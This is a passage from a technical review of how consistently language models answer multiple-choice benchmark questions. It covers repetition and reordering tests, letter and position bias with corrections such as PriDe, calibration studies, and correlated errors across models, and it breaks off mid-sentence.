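In *Small Models Exhibit Limited Answer Consistency in Repetition Trials*, Pinhanez, Cavalin and colleagues (2026) asked models each multiple-choice question ten times, as in the MMLU-Redux results above. They also used MedQA, a set of five-option questions from the US medical licensing exam. A model counts as SURE of a question when at least nine of its ten answers agree. At low temperature, small models, with 2 to 8 billion parameters, were typically SURE of 50% to 85% of the questions. Three models with 50 to 80 billion parameters reached 96% to 99% on MMLU-Redux at their best temperatures.

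The threshold of nine comes from an argument about guessing. Ten right answers out of ten practically rule out uniform guessing, but a model might guess better than chance. The researchers therefore calculated the success rate it would need to reach a given score practically every time.

| Right answers out of 10 | Minimum success rate |
| --- | --- |
| at least 6 | 0.93 |
| at least 8 | 0.98 |
| at least 9 | 0.99 |
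| 10 | 0.9999 |

They considered ten out of ten excessive and settled on nine. The argument doesn't show that a model with nine matching answers has a success rate of 0.99, because much weaker models often pass too. A model with a success rate of 0.9 gets at least nine out of ten right 74% of the time, and one with a rate of 0.8 does so 38% of the time. Even ten right answers out of ten only establish a success rate of at least 0.74, at the usual 95% confidence level.

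The accuracy of the SURE answers is better evidence, because it shows directly how often a repeated answer was right.

| Model and test | Temperature | Share SURE | Accuracy when SURE | Average accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, MMLU-Redux | 0.3 | 79% | 73% | 64.5% |
| Llama-3-8B-instruct, MMLU-Redux | 1.0 | 50% | 86% | 61.6% |
| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, MedQA | 0.3 | 88% | 74% | 71.7% |
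| Bio-Medical-Llama-3-8B, MedQA | 1.0 | 61% | 79% | 69.1% |
| BioMistral-7B, MedQA | 0.3 | 75% | 34% | 37.1% |
| BioMistral-7B, MedQA | 1.0 | 35% | 20% | 32.7% |

The first two models fit the view well. They repeated fewer answers at the higher temperature, but those were right more often. BioMistral's repeated answers, by contrast, were less accurate than its average. Across all the models tested on MedQA at temperature 0.3, the correlation between accuracy when SURE and average accuracy was 0.91. How likely a repeated answer is to be right thus depends heavily on how good the model is at that kind of question.

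Some of the worst MedQA figures may have arisen because the software counted unreadable replies as matching answers. If so, these figures understate how often a repeated choice was correct. At temperature 0.3, the oldest model, Llama-1-7B, was classed as SURE on about 250 questions and got almost none of them right, whereas a model that always chose the same letter would get about a fifth right.

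### Correcting scores for inconsistency

Much the same team went on to change the options as well as repeating the question. For each MedQA question, *Improving Score Reliability of Multiple Choice Benchmarks with Consistency Evaluation* uses 26 versions. Some reorder the options, some replace a distractor with "none of the above", and some pair the right answer with a single distractor. Always picking the same letter fails this test, because the right answer moves. The paper treats the share of questions that a model gets right in every version as its "real knowledge" and uses that share to correct the ordinary score:

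consistency index = 1 − (accuracy − share right in every version)

corrected score = accuracy × consistency index

| Model | Accuracy | Right in every version | Consistency index | Corrected score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.88 | 0.74 |
| MedLlama3 | 0.74 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.32 |
| BioMedical Llama3 | 0.73 | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| BioMistral | 0.38 | 0.11 | 0.73 | 0.28 |

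The clearest example is MedLlama3, which was SURE and right on 71% of the MedQA questions at temperature 0.3 in the repetition experiment. Here it got only 18% right in every version. It lost most of its consistency when the options changed, so identical repetitions had greatly overstated how firmly it knew the answers. The new test is also much stricter, since a model with a 98% chance of answering each version correctly would get all 26 right on only 59% of questions.

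The consistency index is misleading for weak models, since the gap it subtracts can't be larger than the model's accuracy. A model that guesses with 20% accuracy and never gets all 26 versions of a question right has an index of 0.8, higher than every model in the table except GPT-4o. The share of questions right in every version is easier to interpret than either score derived from it.

### The least incorrect option

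Even when a model gives the right answer in every order of the options, it may know less than its consistency suggests. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs May Perform MCQA by Selecting the Least Incorrect Option*, argue that a model may choose an option only because the others look worse. They kept only the questions that a model had answered correctly in every order, and then changed the format.

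In the first test, the model judged each option separately as true or false. For the race puzzle, it would have to accept "Gus comes second" and reject "Eli comes second". In the second, they replaced the right answer with "none of the above", so the model would have to turn down Eli, Finn and Dana and choose the new option. These are the results on MMLU questions without worked examples in the prompt:

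| Model | Accepted the right answer | Rejected a wrong answer | Chose "none of the above" |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 93.3% | 43.7% | 18.3% |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 97.2% | 41.7% | 22.6% |
| ChatGPT-3.5 | 87.6% | 68.5% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 93.6% | 65.9% | 43.6% |
| GPT-4o | 95.1% | 73.0% | 60.3% |

LLaMA 3 70B accepted more than half of the wrong answers to questions that it had answered correctly in every order of the options. When its preferred answer was missing, it usually chose a distractor instead of "none of the above", and did slightly worse than random guessing among four options.

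The team also compared token probabilities in the true/false test. Across the open models, the average probability of a "yes" for the most favored wrong option was 84% to 99% of that for the right answer. This comparison covers only wrong options that the model had accepted, so it exaggerates how close the options are overall.

Defenders of the view can reasonably reply that multiple-choice questions test whether a model can pick the best option, and a model that picks it in every order has shown that it can rank the options. The new formats also test things other than knowledge of the subject. LLaMA 3 70B accepted 97% of right statements and 58% of wrong ones, which suggests that it generally tends to answer "true", in addition to any confusion about the subject. Worked examples in which "none of the above" was correct raised ChatGPT-3.5's score from 23.7% to 48.5% and GPT-4o's from 60.3%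 to 68.6%, so some of the failures came from unfamiliarity with that option. GPT-4o, an old model by late 2026, also did far better than the open models.

However, the reply supports a narrower claim than the original one. A stable choice can show that the model ranks one option above the others, but not that it would notice if they were all wrong. If a puzzle has a faulty answer key or omits the right answer, the model may repeat the least bad option just as consistently.

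Another experiment suggests that models sometimes have partial knowledge about questions they answer incorrectly. The team returned to those questions and asked the models to mark every option that seemed correct. The marked options included the right answer 79% to 94% of the time. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because a model that marks nearly every option will usually include the right one.

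### Persistence when challenged

Researchers can also test a model's answer by asking the model to reconsider. Pawitan and Holmes (2025), in *Confidence in the Reasoning of Large Language Models*, gave three models from 2024 reasoning questions and followed each answer, right or wrong, with "Please think again carefully". Unlike independent repetition, this lets the model see its first answer when it gives the second.

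Two of their question sets had only two options per question. One had 187 questions about whether one event caused another, and the other had 250 about whether an argument was logically valid. When a model changes its answer to such a question, the new answer is right exactly when the first was wrong, so their figures also show how often the abandoned answers were right.

| Questions | Model | First answers abandoned | Accuracy of kept answers | Accuracy of abandoned answers |
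| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Causes | GPT-4o | 17% | 70% | 55% |
| Causes | GPT-4-turbo | 61% | 89% | 58% |
| Causes | Mistral Large 2 | 87% | 100% | 64% |
| Arguments | GPT-4o | 18% | 68% | 39% |
| Arguments | GPT-4-turbo | 88% | 93% | 62% |
| Arguments | Mistral Large 2 | 98% | 80% | 68% |

In all six rows, the models were right more often when they kept an answer, although the last row includes only about five kept answers. On 46 statistical puzzles, 75% of the answers GPT-4-turbo kept were right, compared with 57% of all its first answers. GPT-4o showed hardly any difference on the same puzzles, at 55% and 52%.

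Persistence is therefore some evidence that an answer is correct, but asking a model to check its answers can lower its accuracy. GPT-4-turbo abandoned so many correct answers about arguments that its accuracy fell from 66% to 45%. A model's persistence under one prompt is also weak evidence of how it would behave under another. Mistral abandoned 87% of its answers about causes under one prompt, but only 1% when the prompt explained that the researchers always ask for a second check and came after a question about confidence.

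### Stated confidence and difficulty

Pawitan and Holmes also asked for a confidence score from 0 to 100. GPT-4o and GPT-4-turbo gave a score of 100 to every answer about arguments, though only 62% and 66% of those answers were right. On the questions about causes, GPT-4o was right 80% of the time when its score was at least 95 and 60% of the time when its score was lower. GPT-4-turbo's accuracy was practically the same in both cases.

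A larger study suggests that question difficulty explains part of this overconfidence. Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, tested eleven models on six sets of questions. The models stated an average confidence of 88% and were right 79% of the time. They were overconfident on logic questions from a law-school admission test, where accuracy averaged 58.6%, and underconfident on easier science questions.

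Different tests vary in more than difficulty, so the team built LifeEval to vary difficulty alone. They give the model a person's sex and an age the person has reached. The model then guesses the age at death and estimates the probability that its guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years of the truth. Official US life tables supply the actual probability. The models' estimates averaged 34.2% for the one-year range, compared with an actual figure of 9.6%, and 80.5% for the 20-year range, compared with 92.0%.

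This is the *hard-easy effect*, overconfidence on hard questions and underconfidence on easy ones, which psychologists had already found in people. From the hardest range to the easiest, the actual probability rose by 82 percentage points, but the stated probability rose by only 46. Any confidence signal that responds too weakly to difficulty will produce this pattern, and it will be most inflated on hard puzzles, where a reliable warning would be most useful.

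The effect was much smaller in the five reasoning models. Their stated confidence on LifeEval averaged 53.5%, against an actual probability of 54.2%, while the six chat models averaged 66.5% against 52.8%. The correlation between stated and actual probability was 0.94 for the reasoning models and 0.48 for the chat models. LifeEval is an unusually favorable case, though, because the difficulty is clear from the question, since a one-year range is obviously harder to hit than a 20-year range. The difficulty of a logic puzzle with a tempting wrong answer is not clear from its wording.

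## The view that uneven choices reveal a preference for letters

According to this view, an uneven tally mostly reflects the format of the test. A model can pick C repeatedly, regardless of what C contains, because it favors that letter or that position in the list. The content decides the answer only when it is strong enough to outweigh this preference.

The clearest cases of a preference for letters come from small models of 2023. In *A Study on Large Language Models' Limitations in Multiple-Choice Question Answering*, Khatun and Brown (2024) asked 26 open models whether each of 885 statements, including facts, misconceptions and conspiracy theories, was true. The options were always "Yes" at A, "No" at B, "Unsure / Depends" at C and "Prefer not to answer" at D. "Yes" was right for only about 5% of the statements, but 13 of the models answered A all or nearly all of the time. Those models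 might have been agreeing with everything, so Khatun and Brown repeated the test with the options in random order. They found that 11 of the 13 were choosing the letter A rather than the word "Yes".

When Khatun and Brown read the letter probabilities instead of the written replies, 17 models chose mostly or only A. In 17 of the 26 models, the four letters together had a probability of practically zero, so even the most probable letter was one the model was very unlikely to write. Khatun and Brown suggest that A may have an advantage because it is also a common English word. Models built on Mistral-7B gave a similar spread of answers whatever the order of the options, so letter collapse was not universal even among small models of that time.

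### Why RStd replaced letter counts

Larger models had weaker preferences for particular letters. Zheng and colleagues drew 1,000 MMLU questions, with 250 correct answers at each letter. Llama-30B, an open model from Meta, chose A 34.6% of the time, B 27.3%, C 22.3% and D 15.8%, which gives a pooled SD of 0.069. For ordinary tests, where correct answers may be unevenly distributed across the letters, the team replaced letter counts with RStd, which measures how much accuracy varies with the letter of the correct answer.

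RStd also indicates how far a score depends on where the test's makers put the right answers. The accuracy on questions with gold answers at A approximates what the model would score if every gold answer were at A. Zheng's team checked this by moving all the gold answers to one letter at a time:

| Model | Original order | All at A | All at B | All at C | All at D |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
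| Llama-30B | 53.1% | 68.2% | 54.1% | 50.1% | 41.2% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 67.2% | 65.3% | 68.5% | 74.2% | 60.9% |

With every gold answer at A, Llama-30B beats GPT-3.5-turbo, which it trails by 14 points in the original order. The standard deviation of the last four columns is 9.7 points for Llama-30B and 4.8 for GPT-3.5-turbo, whose RStd in the original order was a similar 5.5. *When Benchmarks are Targets* (Alzahrani, Alyahya and colleagues, 2024) found a larger effect in Llama2-7b, which scored 66.4% with the gold answers at A and 23.4% with them at D. In the same study, small changes to the format of MMLU moved some of the 11 models by up to eight places in the ranking.

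It is unclear where these preferences come from. Zheng's team found that models of different sizes trained on the same data favored different letters, which counts against the obvious explanation that one letter is right more often in the training data. Adding five worked examples to the prompt switched Llama-30B from avoiding C to favoring it.

### Estimating a preference and dividing it out

PriDe, the correction that Zheng's team proposed, treats each letter's probability as a product of two parts: a *prior*, the model's preference for the letter itself, and a belief about the content shown there. Suppose that a model's belief in the race puzzle is 40% for Gus, 30% for Eli, 20% for Finn and 10% for Dana, and that its prior gives A three times the weight of any other letter. Multiplying the two and rescaling each row to 100% gives these probabilities as the names rotate through the letters:

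| Order | A | B | C | D | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Original | Finn 43% | Eli 21% | Gus 29% | Dana 7% | Finn |
| Rotated once | Dana 25% | Finn 17% | Eli 25% | Gus 33% | Gus |
| Rotated twice | Gus 67% | Dana 6% | Finn 11% | Eli 17% | Gus |
| Rotated three times | Eli 56% | Gus 25% | Dana 6% | Finn 13% | Eli |

The prior can be recovered by multiplying the probabilities in each column. Every column contains all four names once, so the beliefs contribute the same factor to each product, and so does the rescaling. Only the prior differs. Column A's product is 3⁴ = 81 times that of any other column, and the fourth root of 81 gives back the factor of 3. In general, with K rotations,

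prior(i) ∝ exp[ (1/K) Σ log P(i | order) ]

Dividing the first row by 3, 1, 1 and 1 and rescaling it restores the beliefs, and the answer changes from Finn to Gus.

Rotating the options in every question would take K times as much computation. PriDe therefore estimates the prior on a small sample, typically 5% of the questions, and divides the average prior out of the model's probabilities on the rest, which the model answers only in their original order. The method needs no answer key, but it makes two assumptions. The first is that, apart from the prior, the order of the options doesn't affect the probability the model gives each answer. The second is that one average prior suits every question. Zheng's team obtained stable priors from samples of 2% to 20% of the questions, which supports the second assumption. Priors from one subject also worked reasonably well on others, though accuracy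 fell slightly when the subjects were very different.

Jeong, Kim and Whangbo (2025), in *SCOPE*, move the right answer instead of adjusting the model's probabilities. They send the model many prompts without meaningful content, record which letters it picks, and then place the right answer more often at letters it rarely picks. Claude 3 Haiku, a small Anthropic model, scored 67.0% on MMLU questions normally and 53.3% when the right answers were placed only at the letters it picks least often.

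But SCOPE may overcorrect. Suppose a model ignores the content and picks A 70% of the time and each of the other three letters 10% of the time. If the chance of placing the right answer at a letter is proportional to 1 divided by that letter's share, the model will score about 13%. With evenly placed answers, it would score 25%, as would any other model that ignores the content.

### Letter or place?

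In an ordinary test, D is both a label and the last position. The system in *PageRecall* (2026), which answers questions about scientific papers, chose A 8 times, B 8 times, C 12 times and D 22 times over 50 questions. That is more uneven than guessing would usually produce (χ² = 10.5), but it can't show whether the system favored the label or the position. Its developers asked each question again with the option texts reversed and rotated, and took a majority vote. Accuracy on a development set rose from 85.4% to 90.2%, though only two answers changed. Because D stayed last in every order, the vote counteracts a preference for either the label or the position without separating the two.

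Zheng's team tried to separate a preference for letters from a preference for positions. Shuffling the labels, so that B could mark any position in the list, barely changed GPT-3.5-turbo's RStd on MMLU, from 5.5 to 5.1. Removing the labels and having the model write out its chosen option reduced it to 1.0. The team concluded that most of the bias came from the letter tokens and that position preferences were weaker and irregular. However, removing the labels also changed how the answer was read, which could account for part of the drop. Without labels, Llama-30B and Falcon-40B still showed considerable bias, and the bias of two Llama 2 models rose slightly on MMLU.

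Alzahrani and colleagues repeated the shuffling test on their own models and found it inconclusive because the bias changed by very different amounts across models. They then replaced the letters with rare symbols with no natural order. The models still showed a bias, and shuffling the symbols changed it unpredictably.

Newer evidence gives more weight to an option's position. Ovcharov (2026), in *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next*, showed models the four options of questions from a Ukrainian examination for judges but withheld the questions. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked the first option 9.2% of the time with Latin letters, 9.8% with Cyrillic letters and 9.0% with digits. If Sonnet were avoiding the token "A", this rate should have changed when the token did. The labels did affect how strongly Sonnet leaned toward the last option.

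Tang and colleagues found something similar when models wrote the questions. Without labels, the models put the right answer first more often, so the labels had apparently limited a preference for first place. The relative influence of label and place seems to depend on the model and the task. The statistics below don't depend on it, because the contents of the options rotate while A stays first and D stays last.

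### Written answers are less biased

Much of the early evidence came from the probability of the first letter token, which exaggerates the bias of some models. Wang and colleagues compared this measure with written replies by shuffling the options and measuring the entropy of the chosen contents, on a scale from 0 bits (the same content every time) to 2 bits. Llama2-7b-Chat's entropy was 1.04 with first tokens and 0.68 with written replies. Gemma-7b-Instruct's fell from 0.87 to 0.56, while Mistral-7b-Instruct's was 0.52 with both.

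The difference depends on how often the first token and the written reply disagree. For Gemma and Llama2-7b, they disagreed on more than half the questions, and written replies had a lower RStd than even PriDe-corrected first tokens. Mistral usually began its reply with its chosen letter, so its first token already reflected its answer fairly well, and PriDe improved it further.

Asking a model to write out its reasoning doesn't necessarily remove the bias. Zheng's team found that doing so lowered GPT-3.5-turbo's RStd only from 5.5 to 4.5 on MMLU and didn't lower it on a set of school science questions.

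### Splitting the pooled SD

*One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Hyunjong Ok, Minjae Park and Jaeho Lee, October 2026) shows that the pooled SD of a test's letters is the product of two simpler quantities if the test uses *balanced orderings*. Orderings are balanced when every content appears equally often at every letter. Rotating the options, as in the race example, achieves this with the least computation.

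Suppose a model answers N questions with K options each, once for each rotation of the options. A question *flips* if the model chooses different content in different rotations. The *flip rate*, F, is the share of questions that flip. If a model always answers A, every question flips, because each rotation puts different content under A.

If a question doesn't flip, the model chooses the same content all K times. That content appears under each letter once, so the model picks each letter once. Each letter's share is exactly 1/K, whether the content is right or wrong.

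Let g(r) be the share of the flipping questions' answers that fall on letter r. Each letter's share of all answers, f(r), is then a weighted average:

f(r) = (1 − F)/K + F·g(r)

Subtracting 1/K from both sides leaves

f(r) − 1/K = F·(g(r) − 1/K)

Squaring both sides, averaging over the letters and taking the square root turns the left side into the pooled SD. The right side becomes F times the standard deviation of g around 1/K, which Ok and his colleagues named the *positional skew*:

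pooled SD = flip rate × positional skew

This is plain arithmetic, with no assumption about how the model works. It also needs no answer key. Consider two invented models that each answer 100 four-option questions in four rotations, for 400 answers:

| | Model X | Model Y |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that flip | 80 | 10 |
| Their answers on A, B, C, D | 104, 72, 72, 72 | 34, 2, 2, 2 |
| Positional skew | 0.043 | 0.346 |
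| Stable questions' answers on each letter | 20 | 90 |
| All answers on A, B, C, D | 124, 92, 92, 92 | 124, 92, 92, 92 |
| Pooled SD | 0.035 | 0.035 |

The two models have identical letter counts but very different problems. Option order affects most of X's answers, and X leans only slightly toward A. Y keeps its answer on 90 questions and chooses A on almost all of the rest. Someone choosing between the models would probably want to know the flip rate, which the pooled SD doesn't show.

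The split also shows what letter counts miss. These are the expected values for four of the patterns introduced earlier, with four options and four rotations:

| Pattern | Flip rate | Positional skew | Pooled SD | Accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Letter collapse | 100% | 0.433 | 0.433 | 25% |
| Uniform guessing | 98% | about 0 | about 0 | 25% |
| Stable correct answers | 0% | undefined | 0 | 100% |
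| Stable wrong answers | 0% | undefined | 0 | 0% |

A model that gives the same wrong content every time has a pooled SD and an RStd of zero, just like a model that is always right. So although an uneven letter tally under balanced orderings is good evidence that letters or positions influence a model's answers, an even tally could come from perfect knowledge, pure guessing or complete error.

The argument fails without balance, because an uneven answer key can then skew the tally. With random sets of four orderings on four-option tests, the pooled SD typically differed from the product by about a sixth, although subtracting the stable questions' contribution makes the two equal again.

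### What the two factors track

Park and Lee measured both factors in 41 checkpoints (released versions of open models) on 12 benchmarks with two, four or ten options, taking the most probable letter token as the answer. In one example, a question about the type of energy a radiator gives off, Phi-3-mini, a small Microsoft model, answered A in all four rotations. A was correct in the original order, where it was "heat", but the model then chose "electrical", "solar" and "light" as each moved to A.

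Across all pairs of checkpoint and benchmark, the flip rate had a Spearman (rank) correlation of −0.95 with accuracy, so more accurate models tended to flip less. Part of this is unavoidable, because a model that flips on a question gets it wrong in at least one rotation. If a is the accuracy averaged over all rotations and K is the number of options, the flip rate can't exceed K(1 − a), so a model with 90% accuracy on a four-option test can flip on at most 40% of the questions. But this limit has no effect when accuracy on a four-option test is 75% or lower, and the correlation in that range was still −0.88.

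The flips seem to come from close decisions. The researchers measured the probability gap between the two most probable letters in the original order and compared flipping questions with stable ones. In the median case, the flipping question had the smaller gap 85% of the time. The figure was 76% among questions that a model got wrong in every order, so the gap does more than separate easy questions from hard ones.

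The positional skew followed the letter prior and correlated only weakly with accuracy (−0.33). Models with more uneven priors had larger skews, even after controlling for accuracy, and answers that flipped tended toward the letters the prior favored. Dividing out the prior reduced the skew by about 36% on average, while dividing out the same prior with its letters scrambled increased it by about 34%. The flip rate changed much less in both cases.

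These results support a limited form of the letter view. A letter preference can decide the answer when the contents of two options are nearly tied, but it explains which letters the changing answers move to better than it explains how many answers change.

### What corrections change

Zheng's PriDe corrects each ordering separately. Another method, the *reversal product*, uses each question in its original order and in reverse. It multiplies the two probabilities the model gives each answer and picks the answer with the largest product. With four options, reversing the order swaps the answers at A and D and those at B and C. A preference that raises A and lowers D by the same factor therefore cancels out, but a preference for the outer letters (A and D) over the inner ones (B and C) remains.

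In the race example, the reversal product partly corrects the model's threefold preference for A. The model originally chose Finn, Gus, Gus and Eli over the four rotations, while the reversal product gives Gus three times and Eli once. In the last rotation, Eli is at A in one order and at D in the other, so Eli gets the threefold boost and Gus gets none. PriDe would choose Gus all four times if it had the exact prior for this question.

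The two methods had quite different effects on the real models. The table covers benchmarks with at least three options. "Placement range" is the difference between a model's best and worst accuracy when all gold answers are placed at the same letter, and "rank reversals" are pairs of models whose order changes with the rotation.

| | No correction | PriDe | Reversal product | PriDe, then reversal |
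| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Questions that stop flipping | – | 3.5% | 15.9% | 16.7% |
| Questions that start flipping | – | 2.7% | 0.9% | 1.0% |
| Average change in skew | – | −32% | −24% | −37% |
| Placement range, points | 16.7 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 5.3 |
| Rank reversals | 15.4% | 15.4% | 10.6% | 10.6% |
| Change in accuracy, points | – | +0.5 | +2.8 | +2.9 |
| Change in stable wrong answers, points | – | +0.3 | +6.2 | +6.6 |

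PriDe and the reversal product reduce the placement range by similar amounts, so comparing accuracy by letter is not enough to choose between them. PriDe mainly redistributes the changing answers, while the reversal product makes many of them stop changing, which also makes the ranking of models more stable.

Stable wrong answers increase by more than twice as much as accuracy does, and nearly two in five of the questions that the reversal product settles end up on a wrong option. In nine out of ten of these cases, though, the model already chose that option most often across the different orders. About two in five of these questions had already been wrong in every rotation, with the answer moving from one distractor to another. Still, a falling flip rate alone isn't enough to conclude that a correction has improved a model's answers.

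The choice of statistic can reverse a comparison. When Ok and his colleagues compared base models with their further-trained releases, the pooled SD and the flip rate moved in opposite directions in about one pair in six, counting only clear changes. They also cite a 2025 study by Guda and colleagues, in which PriDe lowered RStd on average but raised two other measures of bias.

The researchers acknowledge that they analyzed only outputs, so their results can't show what inside a model causes the flips or the letter preferences. Their main results also come from deterministic readouts on mostly English tests. Rotations miss some flips. In the models they ran through all 24 orders of four options, the average flip rate was 47%, compared with 38% for the four rotations.

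### Letter preferences in recent models

Ok and his colleagues also tested three of OpenAI's closed models on 535 MMLU questions. These models can give different answers to the same prompt, so the researchers asked every question twice in its original order. "Repeat disagreement" is the share of questions where those two answers differed, and "reorder disagreement" is the share where the answer differed between the original order and a rotated one.

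| Model | Flip rate | Positional skew | Repeat disagreement | Reorder disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 3.6% | 0.019 | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 34.2% | 0.011 | 16.8% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 11.6% | 0.026 | 6.2% | 6.7% |

For Sol and Terra, changing the order altered the answer about as often as repeating the question unchanged. Only Luna showed a clear extra effect of order, and it was modest. The skews are no larger than chance would produce. The questions on which Luna's answer flipped supplied about 730 answers, for which the guessing formula given earlier predicts a typical value of 0.016. Most of the flips in these models therefore look like random variation between runs, with no detectable preference for a letter.

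In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) reports similar results for eight reasoning models on 1,037 questions from the American law-school admission test. None of the models' letter distributions differed significantly from an even one. Shuffling the options changed whether the answer was right on 0.5% to 6.2% of questions for the six stronger models and on 25% to 30% for the two small ones. Ku argues that the small models' changes were random, since about as many answers went from wrong to right as from right to wrong. This argument is weak because a strong letter preference would produce the same balance if the correct answers were spread evenly across the letters before and after the shuffle. The even letter distributions are better evidence against such a preference.

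Some recent models do strongly prefer certain letters when the content gives them little to go on. Ovcharov found that when the question was hidden, DeepSeek V4 Pro picked B 59% of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 picked D 42% of the time, while GPT-5.6 picked all four letters about equally often. The older Llama 3.1 8B picked A on 92% of the questions and scored 29.2%, which looks better than chance only because A was the correct answer to 29% of them.

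To test whether letter preference alone explained these models' choices, Ovcharov then moved the gold answer to each letter in turn. If a model ignores the content of the options, its accuracy with the gold answer at a given letter equals the rate at which it picks that letter, so the four accuracies must add up to 100%. Sonnet's accuracy ranged from 12.2% with the gold answer at A to 65.0% with it at D, but the four figures added up to 143%. The model was therefore still using the content of the options, despite its strong letter preference and without seeing the questions.

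## The view that repeated wrong answers are systematic errors

A model may also repeat a wrong answer because something in the question leads it to that answer. In the race puzzle, for example, it might pick Eli every time, wherever Eli is in the list. If this view is right, the model should still choose the same wrong answer when the options are reordered, and other models should often make the same mistake.

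### Wrong answers without the passage

Bradley's shuffled tests of GPT-4o are an early demonstration of the first point. The nine questions came from NeoSQuAD, a reading test that gives a passage, a question and three options. GPT-4o saw the questions and options but not the passages. Because the options were shuffled, a model that always chose the same letter would have picked each answer in about 400 of a question's 1,200 repetitions. GPT-4o picked the same wrong answer over 99% of the time on three questions. For each of these, χ² is about 2,300, whereas random guessing among three options would give a value above 6 only 5% of the time.

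Calling these errors of reasoning would go too far. GPT-4o hadn't seen the passage that held the evidence, so "wrong" means only that its choice differed from the answer in that passage. Suppose a puzzle asks who comes second in a race and lists three names, but leaves out the race. A model that always answers "Eli" has a strong preference, but it hasn't reasoned badly, because it had nothing to reason from. With the passage, GPT-4o might have answered all three questions correctly.

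Bradley then removed the question and asked GPT-4o to choose from the list of answers alone. No answer could now be right or wrong, but GPT-4o still chose some answers much more often than others. For one of the three questions, its most common choice stayed the same, so the answer texts alone were enough to produce the preference. For another, its most common choice changed, so the wording of the question had affected the original choice. Bradley doubts that GPT-4o had memorized the test during training, since that should have led it to the right answers.

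### Comparing the mistakes of different models

To find out whether other models make the same mistakes, Bradley used published answers from 37 models to MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with over 12,000 questions and up to ten options each. For each pair of models, the comparison covers only the questions that both got wrong. If two models choose evenly and independently among the wrong options of a question with k options, they match with probability 1/(k − 1), which is 1/9 for ten options. The *z-score* measures how far the actual number of matches lies above the expected number, in standard deviations. The usual formula is

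z = (matches − Σ q(j)) / √[ Σ q(j)(1 − q(j)) ], with q(j) = 1/(k(j) − 1)

where the sums run over the questions both models missed. The lowest z-score among the 666 pairs was 2.97 and the median was 13.15. If the models had chosen evenly and independently, about half of the z-scores would have been negative.

Like χ², a z-score grows with the number of questions, so even a large z-score can reflect a modest excess. The median pair shared about 4,600 errors. If every question had ten options and wrong answers were spread evenly among them, about 510 of those errors (11%) would match. A z-score of 13.15 would require about 790 matches (17%).

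Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, report the match rates themselves, using answers from two public leaderboards:

| | Hugging Face | HELM |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Options per question | 3 to 10, mostly 10 | 4 |
| Match rate when both are wrong | 42.3% | 60% |
| Match rate if errors were even | 12.7% | 33.3% |
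| Pairs above the even rate | 100% | 97.5% |

These results are hard to reconcile with Bradley's, even allowing for the different models. On 4,600 mostly ten-option questions, a match rate of 42% would give a z-score of around 60. Bradley doesn't give a formula for the z-scores, so they are better evidence that the overlap exists than of its size.

Kim and colleagues also examined what makes two models' errors more alike. On the Hugging Face data, sharing a developer added 6.6 percentage points to the match rate and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. Their regression predicts a match rate of 60% for two HELM models of average accuracy, and about 74% if both are one standard deviation more accurate. One possible reason is that stronger models get the easier questions right, so the ones they miss have the most misleading distractors or a faulty answer key.

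### Why uniform choice is a weak comparison

Beating the uniform rate is easy, because test writers rarely produce equally tempting distractors. Suppose that two unrelated models get the race puzzle wrong, and that each picks Eli with probability 76% and Finn and Dana with 12% each. The *collision among wrong answers*, the probability that two wrong answers to the same question are the same, is then

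0.76² + 0.12² + 0.12² = 0.61

This is about the average that Kim and colleagues found on HELM, and the two models in the example share only a tendency to choose Eli.

That is compatible with the view that the errors are systematic, which predicts that wrong answers will concentrate on one distractor, as three quarters of them do here. But it weakens the further claim that models resemble one another in some unusual way, because people taking the same test might well choose Eli just as often.

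A few pairs of models give the same wrong answers too often for tempting distractors to be a likely explanation. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22% of the HELM questions (roughly 3,100), and they chose different wrong answers on only about four of them. Kim and colleagues know of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Either the models have a common origin or something about how they were tested made their answers the same.

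*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* uses a stricter comparison. It compares the wrong answers of OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with those of three Claude models on 46 questions from GPQA, a hard four-option science test. To estimate how often the answers would match by chance, it shuffles the wrong answers among the questions while keeping each model's overall letter counts. The chance rate is therefore higher if, for example, both models rarely choose D.

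| Compared with GPT-4.1 | Both wrong | Same wrong option | Expected by chance | p-value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 15 | 10 | 4.7 | 0.003 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 14 | 10 | 5.3 | 0.005 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 12 | 6 | 3.2 | 0.07 |

Shared letter preferences therefore can't account for all of the agreement. The numbers are small, though, and the three rows are not independent because they all use the same GPT-4.1 answers. Shuffling answers between questions also doesn't correct for a distractor that is especially tempting on its own question.

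### Combining different models

Taking a vote among several models is less useful when they share errors. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same distractor 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the 90.5% of the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, and the paper concludes that the models collectively have the knowledge but that voting can't recover it.

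The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it looks. Fourteen less accurate models can outvote the best one even if their errors are unrelated. On a four-option question, at least one of 15 people guessing at random would be right 98.7% of the time, so the 98.4% is not evidence of collective knowledge. The 87% is the relevant figure, but it may be inflated if it counts questions that only one or two models missed.

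Choosing models from different developers seems to help only a little. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied true/false claims, where there is only one way to be wrong and the question is whether two models are wrong about the same claims. If two models accept false claims at rates p(1) and p(2), and their errors have correlation ρ, the probability that both accept a false claim is

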